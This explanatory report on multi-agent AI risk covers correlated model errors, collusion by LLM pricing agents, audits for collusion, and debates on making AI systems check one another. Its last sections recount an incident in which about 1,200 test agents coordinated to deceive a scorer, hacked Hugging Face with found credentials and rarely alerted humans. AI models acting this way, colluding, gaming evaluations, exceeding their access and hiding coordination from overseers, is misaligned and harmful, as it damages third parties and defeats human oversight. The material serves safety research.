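If the agents share a blind spot, adding more of them can never bring the error rate below 5%. A unanimous vote would also be misleading, because the agents all agree on exactly the questions that none of them can answer.

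Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much models' mistakes overlap. Simply counting agreements would exaggerate the overlap, because two accurate models agree whenever both are right. If each is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on (0.9 × 0.9) + (0.1 × 0.1) = 82% of questions. An existing measure called error consistency corrects for this:

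*k* = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

If the two models are both right or both wrong on 91% of questions, *k* = (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18 = 0.5. A score of 0 means no more overlap than chance would produce, and 1 is the maximum. Goel and colleagues' measure, CAPA, has the same form, but it counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gave to each answer.

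"Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight" applied CAPA, a measure of how similar models' mistakes are, to the answers of 130 models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. The study sorted the models into five bands by accuracy and compared each one only with models in its band from other developers, to avoid comparing closely related models. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, which was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

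All nine models that Goel and colleagues used to judge other models' answers gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy. For example, one large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had done better on multiple-choice versions of the questions, with 51% right against 41%. An agent that checks a similar agent's work may therefore be too lenient.

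These results come from test questions, not from agents working together, and all the models date from before February 2025, so the results don't show how much the mistakes of a company's current agents overlap. But they are a good reason to measure the overlap before counting a second agent, even one from another developer, as an independent check.

Shared models can also make contagion harder to predict. Suppose a test finds that agents adopt 9% of false claims on average. If each agent that adopts a claim passes it once to ten others, each adoption leads to an average of 0.9 new ones, which seems too few for false claims to keep spreading. But if all the agents run on one model, they may nearly all accept the same 9% of claims and reject the rest. Each adoption of one of those accepted claims would then lead to nearly ten more. A tester would need to know how adoption varies from claim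 to claim as well as the average.

### Slow deterioration

Interaction can also cause gradual harm. Darius and colleagues contrast sudden catastrophes, such as a blackout caused by a mistake in an AI-driven power grid, with slow erosion, such as the growth of political polarisation on social media. People notice a sudden catastrophe but may be too late to stop it, whereas slow erosion leaves them time to act but may go unnoticed because no single step looks like a failure.

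In one scenario from Darius and colleagues, agents apply rules and assess people for welfare services. If the agents reuse one another's assessments, an early mistake about a person can carry over from one decision to the next. This could produce a social ranking that nobody designed and that people would find hard to contest. They built the scenario from existing research, and it does not indicate how likely this outcome is.

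The quality of training data could decline when AI systems supply it to one another. It can remain stable if people correct false statements before new models learn from them. Otherwise, models could learn false statements and publish them, adding to the errors that later models learn.

Suppose that in each generation of models, 1% of the statements that were still correct become wrong. An alarm that responds to a 5% drop between generations would never go off, but after 50 generations only about 60% of the original statements would still be correct. A supervisor who compared each generation with the previous one could miss the decline, but would see it by comparing the latest generation with a sample saved at the start.

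## Coordination and collusion

Agents can also do harm by working together well. Whether anyone has reason to object depends on whose interests suffer, which is what separates three words that people often use interchangeably:

- Coordination means fitting actions together, for any purpose. Two couriers' agents coordinate when they choose different loading bays.
- Cooperation is coordination for a shared benefit, often one that requires some restraint. The couriers' agents cooperate when they take turns on a narrow road that neither could use if both entered at once.
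- Collusion is coordination at the expense of a party whose interests the participants were meant to respect. The couriers' agents collude when they agree never to charge a customer less than 12 euros.

Couriers that agree on prices are also cooperating with one another, so evidence that agents help one another does not show whether they are colluding. Harm to an outsider does not show it either, because a courier that wins a job harms the one that loses it but had no duty to let the other win. The duty that colluding agents breach comes from the principal's instructions in a team and mainly from competition law in a market. Competition law expects sellers to decide their prices independently.

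Agents can collude without coordinating prices. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language-model agents that sold several products divided the market among themselves. Huang and colleagues had three agents share a processor. Each agent needed 10 hours, but only 20 hours in total were cheap. An agent that finished a stage of its work could move another agent to the front of the queue. In four of six trials, the first agent moved up the one at the back, in some cases explaining that it was creating an ally. When the move was free, the pair tended to use up the cheap hours, and the third agent could not afford to finish. A fee of $80 per move made the alliance temporary. The pair broke no rule, so calling this collusion assumes that whoever ran the processor wanted all three to finish.

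### Why competition law handles tacit collusion poorly

Collusion is explicit if the participants communicate and reach an agreement, and tacit if each simply expects the others to respond to what it does. For example, two petrol stations on the same road might tacitly keep prices as high as they would under a secret deal, because each owner knows that the other would match any cut within the hour.

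The law treats the two cases very differently. The main US statute prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade, and European Union law prohibits agreements and "concerted practices". Station owners who merely watch each other's signs have done none of these. One practical reason for the difference is that a court can order competitors to stop meeting but can hardly order them to ignore each other's prices.

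Software makes the gap more serious. The economist Timo Klein warned in 2020 that firms may not know what strategy their pricing software has learned (quoted in Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, 2024). A prosecutor would then find no agreement and nobody who intended one. If two agents instead collude explicitly, agreeing on a price in messages their owners never read, a court has to decide whether the owners have agreed to anything.

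Regulators can instead target the conditions that make collusion easier, which does not require proving that software intended to collude. The US Justice Department's settlement with RealPage, whose software helps landlords set rents, restricts the use of competitors' non-public data. Officials are also putting more responsibility on the companies that use such tools. In May 2026, Daniel Glad of the Justice Department said that "'The model did it' is not compliance".

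### How software can learn to punish price cuts

Suppose two sellers each earn 50 a round when they compete and 90 when both keep prices high. If one seller undercuts the other, it earns 130 that round. If the other responds by competing from then on, the first seller earns 50 in each later round. Over three rounds, undercutting at the start earns it 130 + 50 + 50 = 230, compared with 270 if both had kept prices high.

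Whether a cut pays therefore depends on how much the seller values later profits. Let δ be the value of a unit of profit in the next round relative to one now. Keeping the price high is worthwhile if

δ ≥ (130 − 90) ÷ (130 − 50) = 0.5

The threat works only if each seller can see that the other has cut its price.

A program can find such a strategy by trial and error. Emilio Calvano and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested Q-learning, an older method that has nothing to do with language models. The program keeps a table with a row for every pair of prices that the two sellers might have charged last round and a column for every price it could charge next. Each cell estimates the profit that would follow in the long run. The program usually picks the best price in the current row but sometimes tries another at random, then updates the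 cell it used:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + δ × best estimate in the next row)

Here α sets how much a single result changes the estimate. Suppose one program tries a price cut. It earns more at first, but its rival may then learn that its own best reply is a low price, which reduces profits over the next rounds. The loss gradually lowers the estimate for cutting. Because each row of the table depends on the rival's last price, the program can also learn to answer a high price with a high price and a cut with a low price. The low price acts as a punishment, though nobody programmed one.

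Calvano and colleagues measured the result with an index:

(profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A score of 0 means full competition, and 1 means that the sellers earn as much as a single owner of both firms would. In the example, the two sellers together make 180 at high prices and 100 when they compete. If a single owner would make 200, the index is (180 − 100) ÷ (200 − 100) = 0.8.

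Pairs of Q-learning programs typically scored between 0.7 and 0.9, although they had no instruction to collude and could communicate only through prices. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other also cut its price, and both then returned to high prices over several rounds.

Critics doubted that this would happen in real markets. The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn, during which a company would lose money, and a competitor who understood a program could exploit it. Small changes to the design also altered the results.

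### Pricing agents that run on language models

Language models do not need this long training, so Fish and colleagues tested whether they would keep prices high too. Two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds in the same simulated market that Calvano and colleagues used. Each agent was told to maximise long-run profit, but not how demand worked or that its competitor was an AI. It could see the last 100 rounds and keep notes.

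The researchers tried ending these instructions in two ways, with 21 runs for each. In one, they repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability. In the other, they mentioned that charging less than a competitor usually sells more. Both endings led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to higher prices and brought profits close to those of a monopoly. When asked, agents given the first ending also correctly answered that lower prices attract customers, so not knowing this does not explain their higher prices.

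For a product that cost 1 to make, the competitive price was about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.93. Agents with the undercutting ending still charged 1.69 on average, and their profits correspond to about 0.55 on the index. Telling them to prefer earlier profits, which should weaken collusion, made almost no difference. In February 2026, the researchers used GPT-5.2 to repeat the test of the profitability ending, and the average price was 1.79.

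Some agents wrote in their notes about the need to avoid a price war, which gave a clue to the cause. To test whether such notes affected prices, Fish and colleagues reset the simulations to earlier points, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars and ran the next round again. Prices rose by about 0.04, and they fell by about the same amount when the sentence was about undercutting instead. Both changes also erased the agent's other notes, but that alone can't explain why prices moved in opposite directions.

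There is less evidence that actual punishment kept prices high. Among agents with the profitability ending, when one cut its price by 10 cents, the other's next price was only about 1 cent lower on average. In runs that paired the two endings, the agent with the undercutting ending charged less and earned more than its competitor. The agents may have kept prices high to avoid a price war that their competitor would not have started.

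Whether this is collusion depends on the definition. Fish and colleagues define it broadly, as learning algorithms producing prices above the competitive level without anyone designing them to. Huang and colleagues also require that no agent could gain by abandoning the arrangement. Customers pay too much in either case, but the remedies differ. One aggressive competitor could bring prices down if the agents merely avoid cutting prices, but agents that punish cuts might deter that competitor too.

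Companies can also collude through their agents without intending to. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller to collude, its answer was no. A careful merchant could ask the same question, be reassured and still end up with an agent that keeps prices high.

### Replications and possible remedies

Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. The wording again affected prices, but the high prices were only partly replicated. Prices exceeded the competitive level in 76% of runs with the profitability ending and 29% of runs with the undercutting ending, where the average price was below the competitive level. Using language models therefore does not automatically lead to high prices.

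Garra also compared three remedies. A warning in the prompt lowered prices but left them above the competitive level. Deducting expected damages from the agents' profits, with larger deductions for larger overcharges, brought prices close to the competitive level. Adding a third seller that priced at random had the strongest effect, as one would expect if the original agents were timid.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that when GPT-5-mini agents were warned to avoid collusion, prices fell to about 29% below the competitive level, close to cost. But agents told to consider only immediate profit priced just as low without the warning, so the model may overreact to instructions in general. A seller who benefits from high prices also has little reason to add a warning, and a regulator would find it hard to check whether the seller had done so.

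Huang and colleagues' experiment is weaker evidence. Three sellers, each with a unit cost of 10, set prices for ten rounds, and the cheapest made the sale. The researchers counted a run as collusive if prices rose over time or stayed at 15 or more. This happened in one of five runs with basic instructions, none of five with advice to value long-term returns, and three of five when the prompt also gave the agents a patient personality. With so few runs, the differences could easily be due to chance. The researchers call this tacit collusion, but the sellers could message one another every round, so they could have agreed on prices.

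### What happens as the number of sellers grows

Economists expect collusion to be harder to sustain with more sellers. Suppose *n* sellers of the same product share a monopoly profit equally. A seller that undercuts the rest takes nearly all the profit for one round and nothing afterwards. Staying in the arrangement is worthwhile only if δ, the weight a seller gives to the next round's profit relative to this round's, is at least 1 − 1/*n*. That is 0.5 for two sellers, 0.8 for five and 0.99 for 100. Experiments with people fit the prediction. In *Two Are Few and Four Are Many* (2004), Huck, Normann and Oechssler found that pairs of sellers sometimes colluded but groups of four or five did not.

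Calvano and colleagues' programs were more resilient. Their average score on the index fell from 0.85 with two sellers to 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four, which is still far from competition. Keppo and colleagues found a sharper decline among language-model agents, with ten runs for each group size:

| Number of sellers | Average price above the competitive level | Average time until prices settled |
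|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22% | 195 rounds |
| 3 | 36% | 208 rounds |
| 4 | 11% | 542 rounds |
| 5 | 3% | Not within 1,000 rounds |

Impatience probably did not cause the decline. The agents' instructions set δ at 0.95, which in the simple calculation would be enough for 20 sellers, though the comparison is rough because the agents' products were not identical. Their written reasoning also points to uncertainty as the cause, since they wrote more about not knowing what the others would do as the group grew.

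Impatience will matter even less for agents that respond quickly. If competitors answer a price cut within a day and money earns 5% interest a year, δ is about 0.9999, which is high enough in theory for more than 7,000 sellers to sustain collusion. As groups grow, they would struggle more to agree on a price and to notice who had undercut it. Three features of agent populations could make those problems easier to solve.

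All five sellers in Keppo and colleagues' study shared a model and still failed to collude, so a shared model is not enough for collusion. The naming game, in which populations of 200 agents settled on one letter, is a poor guide to pricing because its agents gain by matching each other, whereas a seller gains by charging slightly less than the others. Sharing a pricing method may still help sellers collude. A study of German petrol stations, which Keppo and colleagues cite, found that pricing software raised margins only where all the local competitors had adopted it.

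Agents can also communicate easily, which would address the uncertainty directly. In *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion* (2012), Fonseca and Normann let people acting as sellers talk to one another. Talking raised profits in groups of every size tested, most of all in medium-sized groups, which had trouble colluding without it. There is some evidence that AI agents also use communication to collude. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 test by the company Andon Labs in which language models did so. We can therefore infer little from the five-seller result about agents that can send messages.

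Finally, one party may present itself as many. If a single company runs 1,000 storefronts, each with its own agent, customers face a monopolist in what looks like a crowded market. The agents do not need to punish one another, because the company gains nothing when one of its shops takes sales from another. Competition depends on the number of independent decision-makers, which can be far smaller than the number of agents, as it was on Moltbook. A supplier whose software sets prices for many separate companies is an intermediate case.

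### Auditing a team for collusion

A team of agents has no market price that could show something is wrong. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to audit agents that are supposed to share a goal. It uses tasks that a program can score exactly, such as assigning software jobs, scheduling meetings, or moving patients and supplies between hospitals. It defines collusion as coordination between two or more agents that makes the team's score worse than in normal operation by at least a set amount.

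The audit examines the agents' actions and messages. For actions, it calculates each agent's regret, which is how much more that agent could have earned by choosing differently if the others' choices had stayed the same. The suspected group's advantage is the other agents' average regret minus the group's average regret. If two suspects have regrets of 1 and 3 and the other agents have regrets of 4, 5 and 6, the advantage is 5 − 2 = 3. A language model rates the messages for signs of collusion on a scale from 0 to 5.

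An audit needs both measures because they can give different results. Agents may plan to collude and then act normally, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". They may also gain an advantage without writing anything suspicious.

The main experiment gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel without changing their instructions. The researchers tested 19 models on ten versions of the task each. The pair's advantage rose in 11 of the 19 models, but about half would show a rise by chance if the channel made no difference. The average change in advantage was not statistically significant. The rating of the messages rose reliably, but only by about half a point. A longer test of GPT-4.1-mini showed a statistically significant rise in the pair's advantage, but the researchers had chosen that model because it had already shown a large rise.

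It is also unclear how much of the change in messages was collusion. In one example, an agent used the private channel to say which job it wanted and to suggest that the two agents avoid duplicating work, which is ordinary teamwork. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of having an extra channel. The experiment shows that agents will use a private channel to coordinate, but not that they generally use it against their team.

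When the researchers told the pair to maximise their joint reward, 15 of the 19 models gained an advantage. How much a group could do depended heavily on its members' roles. In the hospital task, groups that included the agent in charge of supplies usually achieved their aims, while groups of ordinary departments often had too few options.

Two countermeasures worked well in small tests. In one, a monitoring model read the private channel and reported any deals to the whole team, which cut the colluding pair's average advantage from 3.8 to 0.4. In the other, agents could check claims about a colleague's availability against a reliable record, and they went from accepting false claims in 8 of 40 cases to accepting none. Real oversight would be harder than either test, because the monitor had access to the channel and the researchers knew which agents were colluding.

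### Drexler's case for making AI systems check one another

If collusion is hard to sustain, people might be able to use AI systems they do not trust to check one another. The engineer Eric Drexler makes this case in *Applying Superintelligence Without Collusion* (2022). Drexler rejects the idea that several superintelligent systems, meaning systems far more capable than people, would inevitably collude and act as one. Some systems could propose solutions while others looked for flaws, and people would rely on the process as a whole without having to trust any one system. The argument depends on four premises:

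1. People can get the benefits of very advanced AI from many separate systems, without building a single all-purpose one.
2. They can make the systems differ enough in training, knowledge and role.
3. They can control what the systems remember and whom they communicate with.
4. A system that exposes a deception can spoil it for all the others.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), published a few months before Drexler's essay, takes the opposing view. Yudkowsky argues that playing AI systems off against each other stops working once they can reason about each other's code. Each could then predict, without exchanging messages, that the others would keep their side of a bargain.

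Drexler's premise about separate systems looks plausible today, since companies already divide work among many agents. But these agents may not be separate systems in his sense. A thousand copies of one model with the same instructions provide little of the independence he relies on, and using copies is the cheapest way to build a team of agents.

The evidence on whether diversity among agents prevents collusion is mixed. Keppo and colleagues' language-model agents failed to sustain high prices against Q-learning programs, which did not respond to the agents' attempts to keep prices stable. Differences in patience or access to data also weakened collusion, though GPT-5-mini agents that differed in these ways still charged 36% to 42% more than the competitive price. Pairing a 32-billion-parameter model with a 14-billion-parameter one barely changed the final price, because the smaller model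 learned to follow the larger. The two models were closely related, however, so this was a weak form of diversity. Models from different developers may not be very independent either, since more accurate models tend to make more similar mistakes.

Communication between agents is difficult to control. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated found a shared message board. Models can also pass hidden messages to one another, so an innocent-looking log does not prove that no deal exists. Blocking every message would not be enough either, because the pricing agents kept prices high without any. They could do so because they met repeatedly and saw each other's past prices. A checker that examines one answer, keeps no memory and never learns who wrote it cannot reward or punish anyone later. Removing memory and repeated contact may therefore prevent more collusion than blocking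 messages, although it would not stop collusion between systems that can predict one another in the way Yudkowsky describes.

The main argument for expecting safety in numbers is that one system can expose a deception by the rest. Suppose each of ten checkers has a 30% chance of reporting a certain flaw. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all ten stay silent is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. If they always decide alike, it is 70%, the same as for a single checker. Even if a checker reports the flaw, others may dismiss the report. In Huang and colleagues' smartphone experiment, a majority of mistaken analysts overrode the engineers who had found the real fault. People would need to investigate a well-supported objection even when every other system disagreed. To avoid a flood of false alarms, they would also need to reward checkers only for objections that prove correct. That is feasible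 when a flaw is easy to confirm once reported, as with many software bugs, but much harder when people cannot judge which system is right.

No experiment so far tests Yudkowsky's objection directly, because it concerns systems far better at predicting one another than the ones in these studies. Whether systems collude also depends largely on what they would gain. Sellers collude because they share the extra profit. A checker whose only goal is to complete its current task has no obvious reason to protect another system's deception, but one with lasting goals of its own might accept a poor score now in return for help later. Drexler's approach is therefore much more promising if developers can train very capable systems without lasting goals of their own.

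## Whether a population can act as a single agent

A population of agents might work as a unit, as a company or a rescue team does. This is collective agency, and it differs from the case of sellers that each keep prices high for their own profit. Collective agency matters to overseers because a group that pursues a goal will look for a way around whatever blocks it.

### Four signs of collective agency

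Nobody can look inside a population and read off its goal, so the evidence has to come from what the members do. An investigator can check their actions and messages for four signs:

| Sign | What to look for | What can look the same |
|---|---|---|
| A shared goal | Members work towards one outcome for the group | Members that each want the same thing for themselves |
| Division of labour | Members take on different parts of a job and use one another's results | A market in which everyone sells what they do best |
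| Costs borne for the group | A member gives up some of its own success so that others benefit | A member with nothing left to lose |
| Adaptation | When a plan fails, the group tries another route to the same end | Many members trying things at random, some of which work |

Other behaviour can resemble each sign, so one sign alone proves little. Reid and colleagues point out that words such as "planning" and "colluding" describe an agent's behaviour and its effects, and do not imply human-like understanding or intent. The same is true of "goal" and "sacrifice" in this section. A population could show all four signs without being conscious.

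### Outcomes that nobody pursues

A population can also move steadily towards an outcome that neither its members nor the group is trying to bring about. Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes processes that tend to end the same way whichever agents carry out the steps. One example is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because, if something distracts one walker, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because anyone can end up at the front and choose the path.

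However, the walkers all want dinner, so their walk does serve a goal. Critch's story of the "production web" is a better example of drift. Companies adopt software that automates management because those without it fall behind. The automated companies trade more and more with one another, too fast for regulators to follow. Eventually they use up farmland, drinking water and other things that people need and machines do not. In a second version, software replaces the engineers before the managers. In a third, banks automate to keep up instead of being bypassed. All three end the same way because competition keeps rewarding whoever automates next.

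Critch calls this pressure a control loop and advises against treating such processes as agents. One way to tell a control loop from an agent is to ask what would happen if the usual steps stopped working. If automation no longer made companies more productive, competition would stop favouring it. The companies would not then look for another way to exhaust the farmland, as they would if they collectively wanted it gone.

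The remedies also differ. Redesigning one company's software would achieve little in the production web, because a competitor would take that company's place, so Critch also recommends reducing the competitive pressure. The story is hypothetical, and one objection is that software that faithfully served a company's shareholders would not use up the water they drink. The story therefore depends either on software whose aims differ from its owners', as Critch supposes, or on harm that no company can prevent by holding back alone.

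### General ability spread across a network

A network might also acquire abilities that nobody planned. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a single system that can do any task people routinely do. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that this level of ability may first appear in a "patchwork AGI", a network of more limited agents with complementary skills.

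Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a financial report. One agent finds company filings, another extracts the figures, a third analyses the trends by running code, and an orchestrator combines the results. They expect such networks to grow because using the most powerful model for every task is expensive, and because protocols such as MCP and A2A make it easier for agents to find and use one another's skills. General ability could build up slowly or arrive suddenly with a better orchestrator. People might also be part of the network, doing narrow jobs for agents that set the objectives.

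The hypothesis is most plausible if single agents remain limited, but they have improved quickly. When the paper appeared in December 2025, most models could complete only software tasks that take a person less than three hours. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR put the figure for public models at up to 27 hours on a newer set of tasks. A network adds less as single agents become more capable, but the argument from cost still holds, because a cheap specialist can be worth using even when a general model could do the job.

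A patchwork AGI would not necessarily be an agent. Tomašev and colleagues write that it could resemble a market, in which prices coordinate members that each pursue their own ends, or a corporation. In describing the corporate form, they draw on the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, who argue that a group can hold views and aims that differ from its members'.

Voting can lead a group to act on a plan that most of its members reject. Suppose three agents will act only if a plan is both legal and affordable. The first thinks it is both, the second thinks it is legal but not affordable, and the third thinks it is affordable but not legal. If they vote on each condition separately, both pass by two to one and the group acts, although the second and third agents each think the plan fails a condition.

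Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for networks that routinely solve tasks none of their members can solve, and for stable clusters of agents that work together closely. These signs would help detect general ability but would not show whether the network had a goal.

### A test for coordination

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) looked for coordination that appears in a group but not in its members taken separately. Ten agents each guessed a whole number, and the guesses had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not communicate and did not know the group's size. After each round, they learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

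Agents do badly in this game if they all react in the same way. Suppose the target is 300 and ten agents each guess 50, for a total of 500. If they all drop to 20, the total is 200, which is too low. They do better if some keep their guess while others change theirs.

Riedl's test uses mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The information that two agents' behaviour, X₁ and X₂, gives about an outcome Y has four parts:

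I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundancy + unique₁ + unique₂ + synergy

Redundancy is the information either agent alone would reveal, unique information is what only one of them reveals, and synergy is what they reveal only together. For example, if two people each toss a fair coin, neither result alone shows whether the coins match, but the two together do, which makes one bit of synergy. If the second coin always copied the first, any information the pair gave about a third event would be redundant.

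Riedl compared three set-ups, each with 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents. Agents in the first had only the rules, agents in the second also had individual personas, and agents in the third had personas and an instruction to think about what the others might do. Synergy exceeded the level expected by chance in all three. The agents' joint behaviour reliably predicted the group's next error only in the third set-up, where more groups had members with distinct, lasting roles than in the other two.

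The study is useful evidence that a prompt can change how a group coordinates, but its evidence for synergy is weaker. In one of the tests, only about 3.5% of groups passed individually, fewer than the roughly 5% expected by chance, so the finding depends on pooling the groups. The third set-up also did not succeed significantly more often than the others. Neither synergy nor redundancy by itself predicted success, but groups with more of both did better. Riedl notes that the study covered a single task and that synergy does not imply sophisticated thought, since very simple systems can have it. Synergy doesn't imply a goal either, so the test tells us more about division of labour than about collective agency as a whole.

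### How 1,200 isolated agents became a group

The fullest evidence about collective agency comes from the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reconstructed what the agents did (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to use one specified flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. The test's creators estimate that the flag cannot be retrieved that way in 30% to 40% of the programs, an unintended fault in the test. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but they downloaded software from the same store, where they could see traces of one another's activity and leave text.

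Late on 8 July, an agent that later called itself PHASEONE10841 concluded that its task was impossible and posted a request for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The participants were a small and far from random minority of the agents that OpenAI had launched. Most of the agents that came across the board had impossible tasks and were already looking for a way to cheat, so the group consisted largely of agents with the same problem.

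### Whether the agents shared a goal

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and believed from it that a scorer would read the record of each agent's work and fail any agent that had obtained its flag in the wrong way. Over the following days, they devoted most of their joint work to getting past this check. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI was not using this check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

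The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort, because the agents hoped to find information there about the scorer. An AI model classified the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons, and the investigators did not check the labels in detail:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
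| A solution to a task, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring to see what they could find | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Restarting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Nearly all the agents wanted information about the scorer, but this is only moderate evidence of a group goal. The information would have helped each agent with its own task as well as helping the others, and only about a fifth of the agents mentioned the others. Stronger evidence is that agents usually shared their discoveries freely, even when this brought no clear benefit to their own task.

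### How they divided the work

About ten hours after the board opened, a second agent arrived with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger running budget. PHASEONE10841 passed on its notes, and the newcomer became the most important coordinator of the effort to deceive the scorer. It sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Agents that accepted them often delegated parts to others. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to this coordinator.

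The group did not depend on one leader. The coordinator's share of assignments fell from about 20% on 9 July to about 5% on 11 July, as others took charge of the attack on Hugging Face. The search for a way in began with a suggestion from PHASEONE10841. Another agent found working login details on 10 July and a way to extract data early the next morning. Hundreds of agents then stopped their other work to join in. Many specialised in particular parts of the attack, which they called lanes. About 700 agents took part. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand joined, some perhaps only briefly.

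Working together also let the agents gather information about the scoring that no single agent could, because an agent stops running once it submits its answer and never sees how the scorer treats it. Some agents arranged for this information to reach the board after they had stopped. At least a dozen others offered suggestions or files to one of these volunteers, whose final message revealed part of how the scoring process starts. However, Wijk and colleagues could not tell how much coordination helped overall, and the group did not find a general way past the scorer during the period they studied.

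### Agents that risked their own tasks

Several of the group's projects needed agents to volunteer for experiments that could ruin their own chances. The coordinator appointed recruiters, which looked for agents with little of their budget left. When one volunteer hesitated, a recruiter urged it to honour its commitment because the result would "save hundreds". The volunteer appears to have gone ahead, and its written reasoning mentioned continuity and fairness. Another agent's run ended during an experiment, and other agents warned the board not to repeat the experiment.

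Many of these sacrifices were smaller than they seem. Agents that had seen a flag produced by the shortcut called themselves "poisoned", because they expected the scorer to fail them whatever they did. One volunteer had a very large budget left but decided that its prospects were "maybe already near zero". By contrast, the agent that first proposed collecting information after submission set up the experiment for itself but removed it minutes before submitting, because it judged the risk to its own task too high.

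Still, the agents were more generous than selfish players in a public goods game, who leave the contributing to others. Wijk and colleagues looked for this kind of free-riding and did not notice any. The agents also rarely traded favours explicitly.

Training may explain this. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, so they may have treated a request on the board as an instruction. If so, the sacrifices show how strongly trained habits can carry over into an unapproved group, and are weaker evidence of loyalty to it. The investigators did not examine the training.

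### How the group adapted, and where it broke down

When one approach failed, the agents moved to another. They first looked for honest solutions, then tried several ways of deceiving the scorer, and then turned to Hugging Face. They also improved how they organised themselves. When the board became too crowded, for example, some agents created personal mailboxes and others copied the idea.

Some of their rules governed who could act and when. Agents used "HOLD" to ask others to wait and "VETO" to block a proposal, and an "owner" controlled a shared resource. In one case, a file that a team needed disappeared while its owner was not responding. Another member had a copy but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could replace the file. It looked at how the team had handled an earlier case, announced a countdown and replaced the file when nobody objected. The owner later returned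 and thanked it.

The rules did not always work. One agent proposed a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, too little time for anyone to answer. Another found that someone had changed its work despite a HOLD and, in the investigators' paraphrase, blamed a "reckless or malign" colleague. On 13 July, one agent admitted accidentally impersonating another and setting off an action in that agent's name.

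The agents generally knew that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another continued but decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. A third asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, and dropped the idea when another agent vetoed it as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access). The agent that vetoed it had found the login details and the first way in.

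None of these objections stopped the attack. In about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, and none of them did. Some took their concerns to the board instead and treated it as a reasonable authority. The group's rules could therefore restrain a member, but they also gave it an alternative to reporting its concerns to the people in charge.

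The attack faded after about 01:30 on 12 July, when many agents stopped running at the same moment, probably because something outside the group ended their runs. All 11 agents that an AI analysis ranked as the attack's main coordinators had stopped by early that morning. So many ordinary members also stopped that we cannot tell whether the group could have carried on without its coordinators.

### The simpler explanation

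The population may have been many similar agents rather than one collective agent, with each member facing similar impossible tasks and wanting the same way out of them. Much of the evidence fits this. Nearly all the agents ran on one model, and almost every agent that joined the attack had a reason of its own. Agents also kept having the same ideas separately. Another group had started a different message board about five hours before PHASEONE10841 posted its request, and two agents appear to have invented mailboxes independently.

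The way the boards formed also resembles one of Critch's agent-agnostic processes. Agents were already leaving each other messages in June. OpenAI erased those messages when it replaced the software store on 6 July. New boards appeared within a day or so of the tests restarting. If PHASEONE10841 had never run, another agent would probably have started a board, because the impossible tasks and the shared store would still have been there.

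But shared wants do not explain everything the agents did once they were in contact. An agent that cared only about its own result would have had little reason to pass on its notes as its budget ran out, wait for an absent owner or help with a stranger's task. If shared wants were the whole explanation, the agents would also have duplicated a great deal of work. They duplicated some, and the coordinator complained about it, but many took on different jobs and built on one another's results.

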